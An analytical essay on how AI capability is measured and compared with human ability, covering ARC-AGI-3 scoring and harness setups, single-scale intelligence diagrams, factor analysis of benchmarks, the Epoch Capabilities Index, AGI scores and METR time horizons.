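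A model can identify what somebody believes and still fail to use that information to predict what they will do. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could nearly always tell that a shopper didn't know about the mould inside a closed can of crisps, but it predicted the shopper's behaviour correctly only about half the time. When the researchers gave it its own earlier answer about what the shopper knew, it predicted the behaviour correctly a little over 80% of the time.

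All these models are out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Newer models' successes on the same stories would be weak evidence too. The transparent-bag story has been online for almost four years, so a model that gets it right may be working out what Sam can see, or it may have been trained on text about the experiment. Researchers can only find out which by testing models on new stories.

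### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers should learn from the people who test babies and animals, since they have always had to study minds that can't explain themselves. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at a large AI conference in 2025, gives them six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in things that aren't human.
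2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out others.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the mistakes, and publish negative results.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. The classic example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 ruled out trickery, and most experts were convinced. Then the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans could no longer answer. Hans had been reading the questioners' faces to see when to stop.

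Controls can take many years to settle a question. In 2007 researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noted that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only after being helped, and found that babies preferred whichever scene had the bouncing. The first group disputed this in 2015. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

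Mitchell's own group applied the fourth principle to ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles simpler than those in ARC-AGI-1. They asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the answer. When people got a grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, against about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as numbers, and one produced a rule about the numerical values, which were only codes. Accuracy alone would have overstated what these models understood. When the models got the puzzles as pictures, accuracy sometimes understated it, because they described the right rule but failed to draw the grid, for instance by getting its size wrong.

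Researchers can reuse a control experiment on newer models, as long as the test items stay secret or are easy to replace. The experiment therefore stays useful after the first model it tested goes out of date. An AI developer might still object that models go out of date in months, so no company can wait seventeen years for an answer. Mitchell complains that people use this argument to dismiss negative results.

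We should also doubt our assumptions about human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. When a model makes a silly mistake, it is easy to laugh and forget how often people make them too.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 score relates to human play

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of small puzzle games, shows how much a comparison can depend on the scoring and the test conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, compares the number of actions a model needs to complete each level, a, with the median among the people who completed that level, h. The model earns (h/a)² for the level, up to a maximum of 115%, so it gets 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the median person and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Levels it doesn't complete earn nothing, and later levels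 count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that plays the first three as efficiently as the median person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

The median leaves out everyone who failed the level. Many people don't finish, and half of those who do are slower than the median, so most people would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

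At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize contrasted humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems scoring below 1%. The forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking" in *momom2's shortform*, meaning that ARC Prize had picked its measures to get the result it wanted. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published the formula, but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. When both are measured the same way, the gap is still enormous, at something like 48% to 1%.

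momom2 also objects that the score can't show superhuman play. This is true of the score itself, because of the cap. But ARC Prize publishes the number of actions too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in September 2026, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

### Test conditions, one at a time

**Time.** *VISTA* (2026) reports that people were supposed to finish each game in 20 minutes and had a hard limit of 30. Models have no time limit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count against them, so they can think for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize limits their actions instead, stopping a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

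**Number of attempts.** Each person had one attempt at each game, without having seen it before. The games were new to the models too, but ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the headline figures are the best of the six scores. Taking the best score makes little difference on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, where all six lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. It matters more on the standard setup, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

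**Instructions.** ARC Prize gave people and models the same short prompt and the same list of possible actions. It didn't tell the models that the number of actions affected their score. People earned $5 for each game they solved, which gave them a reason to finish but no direct reason to use fewer actions.

People see a coloured picture, while models receive a 64 by 64 grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits models more than planning does. The ARC-AGI-3 paper disagrees. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers added software with a suitable strategy, so the paper concludes that the model must have been able to read the grid.

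Neither people nor models have a code interpreter in the official test. In a separate experiment where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers didn't have so much as a notepad.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. People received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. They finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, so a completed game cost roughly $35, and probably more on the harder private games. This makes the model about ten times as expensive. But ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the ratio depends heavily on whether the human cost is measured in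 wages or energy.

### Why one model scored both 100% and 70.3%

The remaining condition is the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. It passes on the model's moves and determines what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

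OpenAI had explained the cause in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. Models like this one write out private reasoning before each move. The standard harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record got too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as it does in its own products. ARC Prize later added a similar setup, the "Provider Adapter", and now reports results from both setups.

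| Model | Games | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize says the two setups measure different things. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down whatever it will need later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with this. ARC Prize also has good reason to be wary of custom software. The strategy software that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another, so the high score mostly reflected the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software.

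Letting a model keep its earlier thoughts is different, because this gives it no information about the games. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking two moves ago, and a test that wiped their memory after each move would be unfair to them. The adapted setup is therefore better for comparing AI with people, and in that setup GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly above the typical person at these games.

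The standard setup is still useful for comparing models with each other, although the choice of setup can reverse their order. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but that score must come from the adapted setup.

Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. The same results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of AGI based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite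 goals, unlike much of the real world.

### What the test-taker learned beforehand

People and models also have very different amounts of experience before they take a test. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

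Words are only part of a child's experience, though. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 got from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the number of bytes may not mean much. Mitchell stresses that children also learn differently, by looking for information and trying things out, whereas a language model in its main phase of training predicts the next word of texts that others have chosen.

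ARC Prize thinks a comparison of intelligence should take this into account, and defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It argues that a developer with enough data and money can train a model to do well at almost any particular task, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the model will handle a task nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its own earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on coloured-grid puzzles, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours the numbers stand for in the puzzles, but nobody had told the model this, so it had probably trained on many similar puzzles.

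The case against counting the amount of training a system needed is that most people who ask about human-level AI want to know what it can do. A patient doesn't care how many X-rays a system was trained on if it reads them better than a radiologist. Each human doctor also has to learn from scratch, whereas a developer can train a model once and run many copies. And it is hard to say where human learning starts, because evolution shaped the brain long before a child hears its first word.

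The first answer matters more for work with little to learn from, such as work in a new scientific field or an unprecedented crisis. The second is enough for jobs that don't change much and have plenty of data.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes after first meeting a game, so earlier experience is left out for people and models alike. ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve, but GPT-6 Astra learns these games in fewer actions than the median person. The action count doesn't measure how much of that result comes from Astra's enormous training, or how much a human tester's result comes from growing up with video games.

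## Whether people and AI systems fit on one scale of intelligence

A popular diagram puts animals, people and machines on a single line from less to more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew one in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, from a less human-centred point of view, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". The blogger Tim Urban turned the line into a staircase in *The AI Revolution* (2015). Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage from it in which a machine two steps above us is as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

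The diagram is a useful warning against assuming that AI will stop improving at the human level. We mostly deal with other people, so the range from the village idiot to Einstein can look like the whole range of intelligence. But people also use the diagram to compare today's AI with humans and to suggest that AI will cross the human range quickly, and these uses require much stronger assumptions.

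People and AI systems fit on one scale of intelligence only if a single number can describe how intelligent anything is. Tasks must also come in roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so that whatever can do a hard task can do the easier ones. Distances on the scale must be meaningful too, because placing Einstein next to the village idiot is meant to show that the gap between them is small.

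Yudkowsky measures that gap by brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most in minor genetic tweaks. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". He may have been thinking of Einstein's achievements, which in physics are far beyond most people's. We can't use similarity of brain design to place an AI on the scale, because an AI has none of those parts.

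### Uneven abilities

Some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. Seeing feels effortless to us, but it evolved over hundreds of millions of years. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity among the things AI systems still struggle with.

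In 2025 one forum user asked people to stop making diagrams that put human and AI intelligence on one line. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write code and speak dozens of languages, but when the user asked for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. The user couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities.

A commenter soon gave OpenAI's o3 the 269-word task, and it succeeded. The user had also written that Gemini couldn't beat the video game Pokémon, but corrected this because Gemini already had, after hundreds of hours and with a lot of help. Another commenter pointed out that language models process tokens rather than words, and compared the 269-word task to asking a person to talk until they have said 269 words beginning with T.

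So these failures were poor evidence of what AI would be unable to do, but better evidence that its abilities have abrupt gaps, which is all the user claimed. Newer models still have such gaps. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed a grade-school arithmetic problem in 2026. But if developers keep fixing each gap within months, the gaps matter less for predicting the next decade than for deciding what to trust a model with today.

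AI abilities are uneven only by comparison with ours. A bat could find humans just as lopsided, with their excellent eyesight and hopeless sonar.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale could adequately represent intelligence, which they define as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to decide how much each should count. Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in understanding everyday scenes, while a person scores 50 and 80. Both average 65, so which one is more intelligent depends on which ability counts for more.

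If intelligence were a single scale and every mind found the same tasks hard, one mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would prove that a system is below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it proves only that the system has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that an AI system has general intelligence.

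AI might also never go through a humanlike stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit this point to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that anyone waiting for AI to act just like us before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

One good reply is that the choice of weights may hardly matter in the long run. A commenter on the 2025 post expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. A system that is behind us on nearly every task is behind on nearly any average of them, and a system that is ahead on nearly every task is likewise ahead on nearly any average. If the commenter is right, the line would be misleading only during the few years in between.

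However, this defence assumes that AI will soon overtake us at nearly everything, so the diagram can't be evidence that it will. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the in-between period to last, with people keeping some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. AI is in that period now, when people have to decide which tasks to hand over and a single line is least useful.

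### A common factor among models

Although AI abilities look uneven next to ours, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test results. He explained it with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. Factor analysis, the statistical method for finding such quantities, looks for the smallest number of them that can account for the correlations between tests.

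*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier attempts to apply this method to AI. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, where 1 would mean that a model's result on one test exactly predicts its result on another. The number of factors varies between studies, though, partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when a factor is strong enough to count. Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors among 29 models in 2023, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 in 2026.

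The best-known attempt to put models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It is meant to compare models that have never taken the same tests, and to track progress for longer than a single benchmark allows, since most benchmarks are saturated within a few years.

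Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When C equals D, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

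Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the two increases are similar in size. The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1.0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 96% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 61% |

Under the formula, the same fairly steady improvement looks like progress nearly stopping on the easy benchmark alone and speeding up on the hard one alone.

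Researchers know the scores and have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer then adjusted the estimates until the formula's predictions came as close as possible to the real scores. The scale has no natural starting point, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to 1.

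The formula fits the results fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation between models on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the one with images. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity and to see whether it would still be useful.

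### Whether one number is enough for models

Zhu's August 2026 paper tests how much a single number leaves out. It uses the public leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis, which runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu focused on 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Some entries are the same model with different settings. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Before looking at the data, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and what would count as confirming them.

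Zhu first looked for separate abilities behind the scores and, by the rule fixed in advance, found only one factor. Even when Zhu extracted three, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own, which suggests that they mostly measure the same thing as the academic ones.

In the other test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the remaining eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors together accounted for 81%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, at least with the simple linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well, the plain average did better than the three factors.

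These results seem to conflict because the tests have different standards of proof. With only 96 entries, a second factor has to be quite strong to stand out from noise, whereas a modest improvement in prediction is easier to detect. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of what distinguishes these models, but that the separate scores are still worth publishing. The three factors also predicted most of the academic benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't particularly about economic ability.

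It is less clear what the main factor is. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, and newer models, like bigger ones, tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is so large that the true change could be zero. A leaderboard of models released many months apart therefore largely ranks them by age.

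None of this puts people on the scale, because a factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, and models differ in other ways than people do. For example, adults can typically repeat back about seven digits, and those who manage more tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. Psychologists can therefore learn something about a person from this test, but they would learn almost nothing about a modern language model, since practically all such models can repeat a hundred digits.

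Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagines models taking human IQ tests and people taking AI benchmarks. Lewis expects that a common factor would still show up in both groups but would be much weaker, because each set of tests suits the group it was made for. Even if people and models each had one dominant factor, the two factors could be different mixtures of abilities. Finding out whether they are the same would require giving both groups the same tests.

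### What the vertical axis means

Many charts of AI progress plot some measure of capability against time. The conclusions readers can draw from such a chart depend on the kind of scale used for capability.

| Type of scale | Everyday example | What it allows people to say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C |
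| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | A has twice as much as B |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted relabelling of the scale. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is permitted. On an interval scale, all the numbers can be multiplied by a positive constant and then have another constant added, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. 20°C therefore isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, the numbers can only be multiplied by a positive constant, because zero means "none".

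Epoch AI's index also can't be used to show that one model is "twice as capable" as another. Ho and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, which would make GPT-5 46% more capable. The public index uses different units and scores them at 150 and 130, which would make GPT-5 only 15% more capable. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both scales have an arbitrary zero.

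Lewis argues that the index isn't really an interval scale either. The sizes of the gaps come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which researchers use by convention, and other curves could fit the scores about as well. It is even possible to change the gaps without changing a single prediction. Define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty L = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + L^α),

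and it gives exactly the same scores as before. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which makes a straight line on a chart. In terms of K, the same models improved by 73% a year, which makes an exponential curve. No benchmark result could show which of these charts is the right one.

This matters because people draw strong conclusions from the shapes of such curves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the top score on the index rose almost twice as fast as before. A smooth relabelling of the scale can't create a sudden bend, so the choice of K or C doesn't explain the speed-up. Lewis suggests that a change in the benchmarks could. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models such as o1, and researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning. If the new benchmarks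 were especially sensitive to the new models' strengths, the index would bend upwards even if progress were steady.

Epoch AI points out that the time horizon measure also sped up in 2024. Lewis thinks a similar change in the mix of tasks could explain this. A real acceleration is still quite plausible, since reasoning models were a major advance, but the data are also consistent with Lewis's explanation. The method Ho and colleagues built to detect accelerations also gave false positives in 38% of simulated cases with no acceleration.

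Even if Lewis's criticism is right, we can still say that one model beats another, provided that the gap between their scores is larger than the uncertainty. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's margin of error for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, ran from about 152 to 158, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

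Even the ranking of two systems can depend on the choice of tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay with a similar argument, compares two Gemini 3 models on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. One solved about 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest, while the other solved about 40% and 20%, so it isn't obvious which is better at mathematics.

Without a proper scale of intelligence, we can't say that an AI system is "halfway to human level", and we can say that one leap was bigger than the last only if the difference is glaring. Lewis allows that people can often put gaps in a rough order without a proper scale. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though nobody has a unit of democracy.

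Ratios are meaningful for quantities with real units. One model can cost half as much as another, finish in a third of the time or solve twice as many of the problems on a test. But it doesn't follow that a model that solves twice as many problems is twice as good at mathematics.

The situation may improve. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm. Scientists took a long time to develop a proper temperature scale, and they needed a theory of heat to do it. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence yet.

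### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts people and AI on one scale. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% by how much of this they have achieved.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of ten components, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by applying factor analysis to about a century of human test results. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones.

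| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks range from naming the shape of a molecule to judging which of two notes is higher, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but don't provide a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two graders may well reach different totals. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score doesn't show how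 current models would do.

GPT-5 lost all 10 points for storing long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience. Developers work around this by giving a model very long inputs or letting it search saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such workarounds hide the weakness and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who only cares whether the work gets done might give credit for a workaround wherever it succeeds, just as an employer doesn't mind a forgetful employee who takes good notes.

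The main objection is to adding up the component scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent at all, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a system could score 90% in total with zero for storing memories, and that it would be like a person with amnesia. They also compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with a score that lets strong parts make up for weak ones.

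The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten components equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine components shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten components but penalises imbalance. The method uses a family of averages,

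M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where the s are the component scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores drag the result down more. For a system with scores of 100 and 25, the average is 62.5 with p = 1 but only 40 with p = −1. Fourati takes the mean of all the results between these two values of p. GPT-5 then scores 24% instead of 58% (a point more than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published), and GPT-4 scores 7%.

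GPT-5's low score of 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If the minimum were 1% instead, GPT-5's score would be about 36%. Fourati also argues that 24% agrees better with GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests don't share a unit. The same reasoning would imply that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, is almost an AGI.

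Changing the arithmetic also can't fix a problem with the components, which come from studies of how people differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from people can't show whether the adapted tests measure the same abilities in machines. For example, a person's reaction time reflects something about their brain, but a model answers faster on better chips without becoming more intelligent.

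Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This capability profile avoids arguments about how to weight and average the scores, and it is more useful to anyone deciding what to do with a system. An employer who needs an assistant to remember last week's meetings can see from the profile that GPT-5 would need outside help with this, but couldn't tell from its total score of 57%.

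## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with intelligence scales by measuring AI in human working time, a unit people already use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

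METR introduced the measure in March 2025, along with a chart that plots models' time horizons against their release dates. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist needs about eight hours for one of the long tasks, speeding up a Python program by making it run on a graphics processor. Software can mark each task.

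METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. If one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2.5.
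3. It runs the AI on every task several times and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success for each length of task. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The formula for the curve, which METR set out in March 2026, is

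p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index.

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Solving for t gives the time horizon at any other success rate:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

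Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to the ones METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table gives the same model's horizon at other success rates.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
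| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The top and bottom rows come only from arithmetic. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it couldn't check the 20% horizon. In a list of the measure's limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

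### What a time horizon doesn't measure

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an AI can work on its own. When AI systems succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three.

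A model with a 50% success rate might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the other half, or it might succeed at each task half the time. METR says actual results fall between these two cases. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Employers also can't hand an AI every task shorter than its time horizon. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human help required, either. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

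An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs aren't software engineering, and most involve other people and goals that no program can score.

The time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR's testers are skilled, but they have never seen the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Professionals working on their own projects rely on earlier conversations and on knowing their own code. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer two hours to fix, but the engineer who wrote the program could fix it in 20 minutes. An AI that fixes half of such bugs has a two-hour horizon, although each success saves the engineer only 20 minutes.

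### From one hour to 12 hours

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the test, removed 15 and revised 53, then retested many of the same models. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

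| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate is inside the old interval, but the estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models mostly rose, which makes progress look faster. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth in the time horizon from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. This happened mainly because METR changed the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

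Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

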